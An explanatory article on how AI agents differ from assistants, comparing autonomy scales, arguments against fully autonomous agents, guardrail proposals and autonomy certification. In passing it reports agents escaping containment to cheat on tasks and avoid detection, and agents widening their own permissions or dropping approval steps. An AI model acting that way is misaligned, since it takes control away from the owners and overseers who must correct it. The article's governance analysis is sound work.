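# From AI assistants to proactive, continually learning agents: levels, mechanisms and control

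## What separates an assistant from an agent

An AI assistant is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. A person types a question, the program returns text, and the person decides what to do next. An AI agent is a software system built on one or more AI models that uses tools to take actions in an environment, such as changing a file or sending an email. Products have moved gradually from assistants towards agents. ChatGPT was only a language model when OpenAI released it in November 2022. OpenAI added web browsing in March 2023, memory in February 2024 and a standard way of connecting to third-party applications in June 2025, according to *Agentic AI*, an explainer from the French data protection authority (Darous, 2026).

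Browsing gave the system more information, memory let one conversation affect the next, and the connections let it change things outside the chat window. None of these alone makes a system start work unasked. In everyday speech, people use "more agentic" for all these different changes, which is one reason definitions of "agent" disagree.

### Model, tools, harness and loop

A present-day agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text using numerical parameters, called weights, which its developers fitted to a vast body of writing. On its own, a model has no memory between calls. It "answers one prompt and stops", according to *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

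A tool is a function that lets the model get outside information or take an action, such as a web search, a calendar query or a command that sends a message. The model cannot run a tool itself, so it produces structured text that names the tool and its inputs, and software called the harness carries out the request. The harness also runs the agent's loop and manages its tools, memory and permissions.

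Suppose an assistant has access to a person's mail and calendar, and that person writes, "Move Thursday's call with the accountant to next week." The harness combines the request, some standing instructions and a description of each tool into a text, which it passes to the model as the agent's observation. The model then chooses an action by returning a request for the calendar tool with Thursday's date. The harness checks that reading the calendar needs no approval and runs the query. It adds the result (a call at three o'clock, with the accountant's address) to the model's next input, and the cycle repeats as the agent searches for free slots and messages the accountant. The cycle ends when the model returns a final answer instead of a tool request, or when the harness reaches a limit on time or steps.

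An agent is more than a script because it reads the results of its actions. *AI Agentic Programming* (Wang, Gong and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent asked to list the ten most visited addresses in a web server's log. The agent writes the program and some tests, then runs them. If a test fails because a log entry has a missing field, the agent adds a check for bad input and reruns the tests, continuing until they all pass.

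*What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) argues that a harness needs four parts of this machinery. Without the loop, the system answers once and stops. Without tools, the model cannot act outside its text window. If the system does not manage what enters that window, old tool outputs fill it on any long task. And without a control mechanism outside the model, nobody can tell whether the agent did what it reports having done. Learning is not one of the four parts, because a harness surrounds a model and need not modify it.

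*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides the same layer into eight components. This finer division helps with safety because it separates the sandbox, which sets the technical boundary on what code can reach, from the permission model, which determines what the agent may do inside that boundary without asking. Neither can replace the other, since an agent can delete the wrong files inside an intact sandbox, and an approval rule cannot contain a process that has already escaped.

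The harness can also greatly affect how well the agent works. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of 50 mobile programming tasks on which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another, a difference of only about five tasks. A controlled comparison on 169 tasks provides better evidence. With the model held fixed, one package of harness changes raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72. The harness can affect safety results too. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' measured tendency to break into out-of-scope systems could be more than 100 times lower with its production harness and instructions than in its research set-up. The figure comes from one evaluation and may not carry over to others, but it suggests that an account of a model's behaviour should specify the software around it.

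### Older definitions

Researchers argued over the word "agent" long before language models existed. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, repeat a remark by the computer scientist Carl Hewitt that the question embarrasses the agent community just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses the rest of AI. Their own "weak notion" of an agent asks for four properties:

- autonomy: it operates without direct intervention by humans or others, and has some control over its actions and internal state
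- social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people
- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in time to changes there
- pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals, beyond responding to events.

The paper opens with imagined scenes from the future. In one, a digital assistant notices an email accepting its owner's conference paper, looks into travel "without prompting" and presents the cheapest options, leaving the owner to make the booking.

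In this tradition, autonomy alone did not make a program an agent. *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development* considers a program that watches for new email and displays an icon when some arrives. The program runs unattended, so it counts as autonomous, but the paper does not consider it an agent because it lacks the flexibility to take the initiative or interact with others to get its job done.

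Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook defines agents much more broadly. Its chapter *Intelligent Agents* counts anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. The chapter sorts agent programs by how they select actions, and the mail assistant can illustrate each type. A simple reflex agent applies fixed rules to the current input, such as flagging any message from the manager. A model-based reflex agent also keeps track of things it cannot currently see, such as which invitations are still unanswered. A goal-based agent looks ahead for actions that lead to a desired situation, such as a meeting that all five participants can attend. A utility-based agent can weigh conflicting goals, for example by trading an early date against a convenient hour.

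Any of these agents can become a learning agent. The original agent becomes the "performance element", which selects actions. A critic compares results with a fixed standard, a learning element uses that feedback to modify the performance element, and a problem generator proposes experiments that may turn out badly now but teach something useful. Russell and Norvig insist that the standard sit outside the agent, or the agent could alter it to fit its own behaviour.

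Russell and Norvig's use of "autonomy" can confuse a modern reader. They say an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own experience. A system that runs unattended for a month on fixed rules therefore has little autonomy by their definition, but plenty by Wooldridge and Jennings's.

### What current definitions share

Today's policy documents have the same problem. The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) compares existing definitions of "AI agent" and "agentic AI" with the elements of the OECD's own definition of an AI system. Both terms describe systems that pursue goals with a degree of autonomy and can perceive and act within physical or virtual environments. According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, a trade-press account of the paper, all 18 sources reviewed mention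 objectives and outputs, and most mention autonomy. Adaptiveness appears often but not in every source, so the common definition leaves open whether an agent learns.

Some definitions distinguish an "AI agent" from "agentic AI" by the number of agents and the scale of the task. In the OECD's summary of the work, an AI agent is a system that uses tools as needed to reach specific goals, while "agentic AI" generally means several coordinated agents that divide up a complex objective and work on it over long periods with little supervision. The European Data Protection Supervisor makes a similar distinction, but Darous shows that others do not. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office applies "agentic AI" to language models integrated with other tools, and the French advisory council CIANum gives one definition for both terms.

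Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, think the multi-agent reading is a mistake, since one system with tools and a goal already acts on the world. They seem to be right on questions of risk, because a single agent with write access to a calendar can cancel the wrong meeting. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 deployed products, set working thresholds instead of choosing a definition. Among other things, a product must reliably make at least three tool calls on its own, choose its own tools and have write access to a computer.

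### Five properties

Much of the disagreement eases once five properties come apart.

Capability is how well a system can perform tasks. It depends on both the model and the harness, as the programming scores above show.

Agency is the capacity to form and carry out intended actions, and it grows with the tools a system has. "Intended" is used here in the broad sense of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), where an intention is whatever prompts an action, and doesn't imply an inner life. The OECD paper is stricter, according to PPC Land, and ties agency to independent goal formulation and long-term reasoning.

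Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design a system to operate without its user's involvement. They distinguish it from agency, which depends on what the system can do. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has low agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs continuously in the background and works through thousands of sums unsupervised. An agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents has more agency, but it has less autonomy if it keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback. Developers decide how often an agent consults its user, so autonomy need not rise as models improve.

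Proactivity is acting on an anticipated need without an explicit request. It differs from autonomy, though the two are easy to confuse because both involve the user doing less. An agent that spends six hours reconciling a year of bank statements on request is autonomous without being proactive. An assistant at the lowest of Feng and colleagues' levels can be proactive without being autonomous. It may detect that its user has opened a search engine and suggest queries, but it executes nothing until the user agrees.

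Learning after release means that experience on one task changes how the system handles later ones. Wang and colleagues' coding agent is a borderline case. It adapts to a failed test within the task, but it will handle the next missing field just as it handled this one unless something carries over when the task ends, such as a note, a stored procedure or changed weights.

### Four versions of one assistant

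The assistant with access to one person's mail and calendar can take four forms.

1. It answers when asked. The owner wants to know when the landlord last wrote about the deposit, and the assistant searches the mail and replies. It can read but cannot send or change anything.
2. It completes delegated tasks. The owner asks for an hour with two colleagues next week. The assistant writes to both, gets a refusal from one, proposes another time and books it. One request has led to a string of actions, some of them visible to other people.
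3. It starts work itself. An airline's cancellation notice arrives overnight, and nobody has asked for anything. The assistant looks up other flights and moves the morning's first meeting, or, in a more cautious design, leaves a draft for the owner to approve.
4. It also changes with experience. The owner has undone three bookings before ten o'clock, so the assistant stores a rule against early meetings and applies it from then on. The same request can have different results in March and in October, though no developer has touched the software.

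In the first version, a wrong answer about the landlord does no harm until the owner acts on it. In the second, a wrong booking does harm directly, but the owner at least knows that a booking was under way. In the third, the owner may not know that there was a task at all. In the fourth, the assistant handling the mail in autumn has changed somewhat since the owner tried it out and came to trust it in spring.

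### Is it a continuum?

The properties that separate an agent from an assistant come in degrees. The owner can let the assistant read mail, then draft it, then send it, and can require approval for every message, only for messages to strangers, or for none. Even the loop has a minimal case, since *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats a single model call as a special case of an agent call, with only one call and no external action.

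Osmond and Jego reject the idea that autonomy is a sliding scale. They argue that it arrives with a change of architecture, from a single pass through a model to a repeating loop with tools, and that regulators who write of "levels" miss this change. On their account, a state-of-the-art model that only generates text has no agency, while a smaller, older model in a loop with write access to a database has a great deal. They have a point that there is a real threshold between reading mail and being able to send it, and that a more powerful model is not enough to cross it. But systems with identical architecture still differ by degrees in how often they must stop and ask. Part of the dispute is over the word "autonomy", which Osmond and Jego use for the loop and Feng and colleagues use for operating without the user's involvement.

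The more serious problem with "continuum" is that it suggests a single line. The four versions of the mail assistant fall in order only because each was built on the one before. A different assistant might only sort the inbox, learning every day from what its owner opens but never sending a message. It would learn a lot while having almost no agency. Another might start work whenever a message arrives but always stop at a draft. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore describe agents by profiles on four dimensions (autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality) and argue that each dimension raises its own governance questions.

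The owner of the mail assistant also has a different remedy for each property. Removing the send tool reduces its agency, and requiring approval reduces its autonomy. Limiting it to explicit requests ends its proactivity, and clearing its stored rules undoes what it has learned. But the remedies can interfere with one another, because a system that learns may change its other properties too. An assistant that can write itself a new tool or widen its own permissions can gain agency or autonomy through learning, and the limits its owner set earlier may no longer describe what it can do.

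## Scales that rank systems from assistant to autonomous agent

Researchers have proposed numbered scales for buyers, regulators and developers who want a short way to state how far a system has moved from assistant towards agent. The three in this section rank systems by what the user still does, by how much of the program the model controls, and by how person and machine interact. All three have "full autonomy" at the top, but the phrase means something different in each.

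Such scales are much older than language models. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, trace them to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who described ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea vehicles. At the lowest level the human does everything, in the middle the computer proposes an action and carries it out if the human approves, and at the highest level it decides and acts without regard to the human. The best-known descendant is the scale of driving automation from SAE International, an engineering standards body, which runs from 0 (none) to 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere). In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens gave the standard human-factors objection to a single scale. A machine can automate the gathering of information, its analysis, the choice of an action and the action itself to different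 degrees, which one number cannot show. For example, a mail assistant that reads and sorts everything unaided but never chooses or sends a reply is highly automated in gathering and analysis but hardly at all in choosing and acting.

### Levels set by the user's role

Feng and colleagues look at how user and agent interact and hold everything else fixed. Their worked example has one frontier model, one set of tools (browsing, running code, writing documents) and one request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. Only the user's role changes:

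- Level 1, operator: the user plans the research and does most of it, while the agent supplies summaries or code completions on demand.
- Level 2, collaborator: the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user can take over any of the agent's tasks at any time.
- Level 3, consultant: the agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for preferences and expertise. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over.
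- Level 4, approver: the agent contacts the user only when something blocks it, such as a login page, a failure it cannot get past or an action that needs a signature.
- Level 5, observer: the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

A system moves up the scale as its user loses means of control. Between levels 2 and 3, the user may lose the power to take over, and between levels 4 and 5, the user loses the power to refuse individual actions. Sometimes the difference is in how the agent phrases a question. Before writing the final report, the level 3 agent may ask what the user wants from the report, whereas the level 4 agent has already chosen a casual document with bullet points and asks the user to approve it.

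*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil, also separates autonomy from capability, but criticises the scale for offering no procedure for judging what an agent can do or how serious its mistakes would be. The framework gives each agent two grades, one for capability and one for the autonomy its organisation allows. The capability grade sets a ceiling, and reviewers choose a permission level at or below it after weighing risk, reversibility and who would answer for a failure. Similarly, an employee may be able to sign a contract but still need a manager's approval.

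### Levels set by control of the program

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how far the model's output determines what the program does next. In a "simple processor", the program just displays the output. In a "router", the output selects between branches that a developer wrote. At the "tool call" level, the model picks a function and fills in its inputs. A "multi-step agent" also decides whether to continue and which step comes next, so humans decide only which functions exist. A "fully autonomous agent" writes new code and runs it.

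An auditor can apply most of this scale by reading source code, without observing users. This takes little effort, but it means the scale doesn't account for what the system is permitted to do. If the owner of the mail assistant starts to require approval for every message, the level stays the same because the model still chooses the next step.

The top level has a more awkward ambiguity, because the paper defines it in two ways. In the table of levels, a system qualifies if the model creates and executes new code. The coding agent from the previous section, which wrote a program to count addresses in a server log, meets that test even if it works inside a sandbox and its user approves every run. Elsewhere in the paper, Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy more narrowly, as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints". This narrower definition, which fits the paper's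 argument better, covers only systems that can get past the limits people have set, while the table's test also covers ordinary coding assistants.

### Autonomy kept apart from skill

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) proposes a way to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as a person at most tasks. It first grades a system's performance against people. "Emerging" systems equal or slightly beat an unskilled person. "Competent", "Expert" and "Exceptional" systems reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults, and "Superhuman" systems outperform everybody. A second grade records whether the system reaches that level on a narrow task or across a wide range of tasks. The paper rates the chess program Deep Blue as Exceptional but narrow, and the ChatGPT of 2023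 as general but only Emerging.

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, which starts at level 0 with no AI. At level 1 the AI is a tool that takes over mundane parts of a task the human fully controls. At level 2 it is a consultant, with a substantive role "but only when invoked by a human". At level 3 it is a collaborator that works out goals and tasks with the human as an equal, and at level 4 it is an expert that drives the interaction while the human gives guidance or does subtasks. Level 5 is "AI as an Agent", which is fully autonomous. The role names can confuse readers who compare papers, because Feng and colleagues use "consultant" for the user rather than the AI.

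In this framework, higher skill "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy but doesn't determine which level is used. Morris and colleagues expect level 5 to become workable only with Exceptional AGI or better, but a designer may still choose a lower level, or no AI at all, as for a driving test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of ways to define AGI, credits the framework with stating exactly what role autonomy plays in the classification.

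Feng and colleagues object that powerful models make effective agents at every level of autonomy, including the low ones. Their unsupervised calculator agent also shows that a system can have a lot of autonomy with very little skill. The two positions are compatible if "unlocking" means that a style of interaction starts to work well enough for wide adoption. The claim is wrong if it means that autonomy technically requires skill, since anyone can leave a poor agent running unattended.

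### One assistant on three scales

The table applies the published definitions to the four forms of the mail-and-calendar assistant. None of the three papers discusses this assistant, and several placements depend on details of its design.

| Form of the assistant | Feng and colleagues: user's role | Mitchell and colleagues: control of the program | Morris and colleagues: style of interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
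| Answers when asked | Level 1, operator | Tool call | Level 1, tool |
| Completes delegated tasks | Level 4, approver, if it asks only when blocked | Multi-step agent | Level 2, consultant, by who starts the work; level 4, expert, by who leads it |
| Starts work itself | Unclear, because nobody made a request; nearest to level 4 if it acts, level 1 or 4 if it leaves a draft | Multi-step agent | Level 4, expert, if it leaves a draft; level 5, agent, if it acts |
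| Also changes with experience | No change from the row above | Multi-step agent, unless it writes and runs new code | No change from the row above |

The scales nearly agree on how to classify the assistant that finds the landlord's last message, but a change its owner would never notice can alter that classification. If the model may decide to run another search, it controls the loop, which makes the assistant a multi-step agent on Mitchell and colleagues' scale.

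The scales differ more on delegated scheduling. The assistant chooses a time and books it without consulting its owner, which suggests level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale. If it first showed the owner a plan and asked for preferences, it would drop to level 3 on that scale but stay at the same level on the program-flow scale. It is hard to place on Morris and colleagues' scale because the levels combine who starts the work with who leads it. A human invokes the assistant, as at level 2, but the assistant then drives the interaction, as at level 4.

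The highest levels of the three scales also differ. Feng and colleagues' level 5 agent cannot consult its user. Morris and colleagues assume that theirs acts in an aligned way without continuous oversight and "knows when to consult humans". An assistant that runs for a month on a fixed set of tools and asks its owner about anything unusual could therefore count as fully autonomous for Morris and colleagues, an approver-level agent for Feng and colleagues, and a multi-step agent for Mitchell and colleagues. A law or company policy that refers to "fully autonomous agents" needs to specify which definition it uses.

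Other scales also take an agent's judgement into account. Mirsky's six-level scale, in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), reserves level 3 for agents that can decide when to hand control back to a human. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) places its agents at level 2 because they sent email, ran shell commands and managed files by themselves, but could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence. Poor judgement therefore lowers an agent's level on this scale. A low level does not mean low risk, however, because an agent with shell access and poor judgement needs more supervision than one that can recognise its limits.

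### Work that nobody requested

Feng and colleagues' scale allows for unrequested suggestions even at level 1. Work that the agent starts and carries out itself fits less easily, because they define the user as whoever "issues an initial request". In their example, a chatbot passes a person's medical question to a specialist agent. The chatbot is still the user if the specialist replies with questions, since it made the original request. But when the airline's cancellation notice reaches the mail assistant overnight, nobody has requested anything. Taken literally, the definition leaves the assistant with no user, and the scale sets an agent's level by its user's role. Treating the owner's original set-up as a standing request would make the levels usable again, but everything the assistant does would then count as requested, and the scale could no longer distinguish a booking the owner delegated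 from one the assistant initiated.

The cautious assistant, which prepares a new itinerary and leaves it as a draft, poses a different problem because it matches parts of two levels. It executes nothing without approval, like a level 1 agent, but it does all the planning and needs only a yes, like a level 4 agent. Feng and colleagues assume that an agent gains control over planning and execution more or less together. Parasuraman's objection applies here too, because the choice of action is automated while the action itself is left to a person.

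Mitchell and colleagues list proactivity among the functions an agent may offer, separately from their ladder. Their examples include a system that monitors a refrigerator and buys whatever is running out without its owner's knowledge, and a smart thermostat that adjusts the heating based on patterns it has learned. A thermostat without a language model could act without being asked and still not rank above the bottom level of a ladder based on what the model controls.

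Of the three scales, only Morris and colleagues' includes a condition on what triggers a system to act, which is that a level 2 system waits for a human to invoke it. This condition is coarse, because an assistant that books flights on request meets it but one that only suggests search terms unprompted does not.

A scale can distinguish these cases if it treats self-initiation as a separate dimension. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) grades systems on seven dimensions, with levels that begin at "dormant". A "responsive" system reacts only to explicit triggers, a "conditioned" one follows fixed rules or schedules, and a "contextual" one adapts to its surroundings. A bot that sends the same email every Monday therefore ranks above an ordinary chatbot, which is correct as a measure of who starts the work but would make no sense as an overall ranking.

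Not everyone accepts that proactivity is separate from autonomy. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) calls it essential to full autonomy, because an agent that only reacts may exhaust its resources or fail to adapt. However, the proactive behaviour it describes is mostly self-maintenance. A robot that must run unattended for months, for example, needs to recharge before its battery is empty. Long operation without a user does not require an agent to anticipate anyone's wishes, which is the kind of proactivity at issue in an assistant.

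### Change over time

None of the three scales ranks a system higher merely because it has learned from experience. When the mail assistant stores a rule against early meetings, its owner's role stays the same, and so does its level on Feng and colleagues' scale. Learning could still change the level indirectly. An assistant might learn that its owner approves every itinerary and stop asking for approval. It would then be acting without consulting its owner, though nobody had decided that it should. Reassessing the system would reveal the change, but the level alone gives no reason to reassess it.

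On Mitchell and colleagues' scale, learning raises a system's level only when it takes the form of code. On the broad reading, an assistant that writes and runs a new tool reaches the top level, even if the tool only converts dates, while one that saves a sentence in its notes does not, even if the sentence is "cancel without asking". The paper lists adaptability as a function and defines it as updating actions in response to new information or a changed context, which covers adjustment within a task as well as lasting change.

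Morris and colleagues count the ability to learn new skills as a capability, and think it may speed up a system's progress to the next level. Their framework can therefore record that a system is able to learn, but not what a deployed copy has learned since its assessment. This is partly because one of their principles is to grade a system's potential, not its deployment.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) measures change directly. To qualify as "Self-Improving AI", a system must show a positive rate of improvement, defined as capability gained per unit of resource used, for at least seven consecutive days in at least one domain, with auditable records of what it changed. Measuring over a week is better than taking a single snapshot, but the test checks only for improvement, so a system could pass by getting faster at booking flights even if it also became more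 careless about whose meetings it moved.

The same scale puts self-improvement above tool-using agents and below "Baby AGI", as though systems learned only after they could act. The inbox sorter from the previous section doesn't fit that order, because it learns every day but never sends a message. *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (Eslami and Yu, 2025) similarly reserves "reflective self-modification" of plans or objectives for the highest of its six levels of agency. But it keeps agency separate from SAE's driving levels, so a car with a human at the wheel could have a highly agentic assistant.

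The alternative to a single scale is to assess several properties separately. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) organises its survey of evaluation methods around five dimensions, including learning and adaptation, autonomy, and goal-directed behaviour. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) keeps a six-level scale for autonomy in research but requires separate reports of capability, generality, reliability and risk.

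Liu and colleagues include Feng and colleagues' levels in a larger risk assessment. Reviewers also score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including how long it keeps memory and whether its actions can be undone. A single 3 puts the system in the high-risk tier, whatever its other scores. Long-term memory scores a 3, so it is enough to put a system in that tier. The rule flags assistants that change with experience, which all three main scales miss, but it also puts the harmless inbox sorter in the same tier as an agent that can move money.

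### Whether to build fully autonomous agents

Mitchell and colleagues designed their scale to support their argument that developers should not build systems at its highest level.

1. Each level up transfers some control from people to the system.
2. The models underneath are sometimes inaccurate and inconsistent, whatever the level.
3. More control lets those faults do more harm. A person can check one wrong answer, but a multi-step agent builds further steps on it, and an agent with access to more systems can leak or damage more.
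4. At the top level, human limits stop being dependable. Below it, developers control what code the agent can reach and can, for example, block contact with third parties. An agent that writes its own code may open breaches they never foresaw, or override human control altogether.
5. Full autonomy has no clear benefit to set against these harms, whereas semi-autonomous systems can be useful while people keep some control.
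6. Developers should therefore stop short of full autonomy.

To support the third step, Mitchell and colleagues gathered claims about agents from industry surveys, case studies and news reports, sorted them under values such as privacy, safety and efficiency, and reasoned about how autonomy affects each value. They did not measure how often agents at each level cause harm. For some values (assistiveness, efficiency and relevance), they concluded that both benefits and risks grow with autonomy.

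The historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people found the error by comparing different warning systems. The incident is a good reason to keep a human between a warning and a nuclear launch, but it gives weaker support for stopping an agent from writing a script to organize a calendar.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. If a harness runs the agent's code inside a sandbox that the agent cannot alter, predefined limits still apply, and on the narrow definition the agent isn't fully autonomous. It then matters whether such boundaries hold, and recent events favour Mitchell and colleagues on this point. Yoshua Bengio's September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes incidents from the preceding months in which agents escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks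 and tried to avoid detection.

The fifth step is the weakest. In their appendix, Mitchell and colleagues credit full autonomy with the complete automation of complex processes, so "no clear benefit" must mean no benefit large enough to outweigh the harm, a claim that needs more argument than they give. They consider the hope that AGI will help with problems such as climate change and hunger, but answer that AGI, if anyone builds it, should also remain under some human control.

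Feng and colleagues cite this paper and, in effect, partly reply to it. They argue that autonomy is a design decision, so a model that can write any code can still work at level 1, and developers need not hold back capability to keep control. They are nearly as cautious about their own level 5 as Mitchell and colleagues, and accept that its risks may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They would allow exceptions for agents in closed environments, and for material so complex that a user's intervention makes the result worse.

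They also give a reason to distrust a strict cutoff between levels 4 and 5. An agent that can earn money after one routine approval is about as risky as one that needs no approval. On that view, banning level 5 would achieve little if users at level 4 approve every request.

The essayist Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competition pushes developers away from restraint. The essay responds to Holden Karnofsky's proposal for "tool AI", software that calculates the best action and displays it, whereas an agent would also carry it out. Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which suggests a route but leaves the driving to someone else.

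Gwern's economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule about bottlenecks. If human checking takes a share *h* of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times faster. When checking takes half the time, the limit is a factor of two. The person also becomes more of a bottleneck as the machine improves. If a person and a program each take half an hour of a job, and the program becomes ten times faster, the job takes 33 minutes and the person accounts for 91% of it. Gwern finds the same pattern in "advanced chess", where people play with computer help. Players at first chose most of the moves themselves, then picked among the computer's suggestions, and by about 2007 were losing games through slips as trivial as a misclick.

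Agents should also be more intelligent, the argument goes, because a system that can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think should learn better than one that can't. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent must do at least as well as the best tool, since an agent can always decline to act and only answer, as a tool does. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and it compares performance, not safety. It is also unclear how much the proof matters in practice for language models, because they get much of their ability from predicting existing text, and the same model can run as either a tool or an agent.

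The economic half of the argument looks stronger today because products have moved from chat windows towards agents. It does not refute Mitchell and colleagues, since demand for agents does not make them safe, but it does undermine reliance on each developer's good sense. If slower, more closely supervised products lose customers, developers can still choose to limit autonomy, but they will lose money by doing so, and restraint probably needs a rule that also binds their competitors. Gwern allows that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents, though the economic pressure would remain.

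### Building systems without agency

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", trained to explain the world rather than to act in it or please people. It would have two parts, a world model that generates theories to account for data and an inference machine that answers questions using those theories. The Scientist AI is meant to report what is likely to be true, whereas Karnofsky's tool ranks possible actions by how well they serve some aim.

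Researchers could use such a system to speed up science, including safety research, and it could also serve as a guardrail on ordinary agents. For instance, before the mail assistant cancelled a flight, the guardrail could estimate the probability that cancelling would cause harm, and the harness could block the cancellation if that probability was too high.

Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to pursue this idea, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Canada and Germany have since jointly committed up to $300 million, according to a September 2026 LawZero release on PR Newswire. In July 2026, Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* reported on LawZero's formal safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) for a non-agentic AI that would watch, judge and block other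 models.

A guardrail of this kind answers part of Gwern's economic objection, since a software check need not wait for a person, but it does not answer the intelligence objection. If choosing its own experiments makes a learner better, a guardrail that never does so may fall behind the agents it has to judge. A model without agency can also become part of a highly agentic system. Anyone could connect its answers to a harness that acts on them, and people can act on them too. Gwern points out that drivers who follow a navigation app's directions collectively change the traffic, although the app controls no car, and that users check a tool's answers less the more they trust it.

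### Autonomy certificates

For agents that developers do build, Feng and colleagues propose a certificate that states the highest level at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would cover one technical specification (the model, prompts and tools) in one environment. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent to an outside body, which might be a government institute, a non-profit or a company. The developer would also submit an "autonomy case", an evidence-backed argument that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The outside body would run private tests and, if satisfied, attach a certificate to the agent's metadata, where other developers and agents can read it.

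Evaluators could then use the certificate to decide what to test. They might focus on long-term planning at levels 4 and 5, and on whether the agent asks for help at the right moments at levels 2 and 3. Someone assembling a team of agents could also use it to avoid choosing only level 1 agents that all wait for instructions, or only level 5 agents that barely communicate.

Issuing certificates requires a way to measure autonomy, and Feng and colleagues sketch an "assisted evaluation". The tester sets a success threshold *T* and first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. An agent that reaches *T* is at level 5. Otherwise, the tester repeats the tasks with the kind of involvement typical of level 4, then level 3 and so on, and assigns the first level at which the agent reaches *T*. Placing an agent at level 1 can take five rounds, although a tester who can guess the level well may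 start lower.

This test has a flaw that matters for safety. It measures the least help an agent needs to succeed, which depends on the agent's skill as well as its design. An incompetent agent that never asks permission would fail the unassisted round and might improve only with a lot of help, so the tester could certify it at level 2. In use, it would still act badly and without permission. A better test would also record what the agent does when help is available and it should ask, including on tasks where asking takes time or loses points.

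Feng and colleagues compare their proposal to the certificates that Cloudflare issues to websites, but those depend on basic configuration requirements, while an autonomy certificate predicts behaviour. A certificate can't hold an agent to its level by itself, so the harness would have to enforce the matching permissions, for example by refusing to send a message the owner hasn't approved. The certificate would also need to state what may prompt the agent to start work, since the five levels don't specify this.

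Certification is hardest for agents that learn, because a certificate covers one set of specifications in one environment, and a change to either can invalidate it. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a developer who gives an agent a new tool that can alter a database would have to apply again, though minor updates might be approved faster. Liu and colleagues likewise call for reassessment whenever an agent's capabilities, tools or deployment context change. Both rules suit software that a developer updates a few times a year, but a mail assistant that saves a new rule every week would need a weekly renewal or a certificate that specifies in advance which parts of itself the assistant may change and by how much.

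## How much independence agents have in practice

An autonomy certificate would need to be based on measurements. So far, researchers have measured autonomy using test tasks, records of real use and the code that runs an agent. These results are hard to combine. For example, a model may be able to finish a day's work in a test, but in real use its users may stop it every few minutes and its developer may have switched off half its tools.

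### The length of task a model can finish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to do it, which serves as a proxy for its difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

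To find it, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt tasks as fast as they can. For most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then runs the model six times on each task, checks suspicious runs for cheating and fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

where P is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. For an 80% chance, (t/h)ᵝ must equal one quarter, so if β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of only one hour.

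A 50% success rate can also be an average over tasks an agent always completes and tasks it always fails. A GPT-5 agent had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The most quoted time horizon, nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, dates from December 2025 and is long out of date. Horizons have been doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR (2026) introduced in January take people eight hours or more, so there is little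 data on long tasks.

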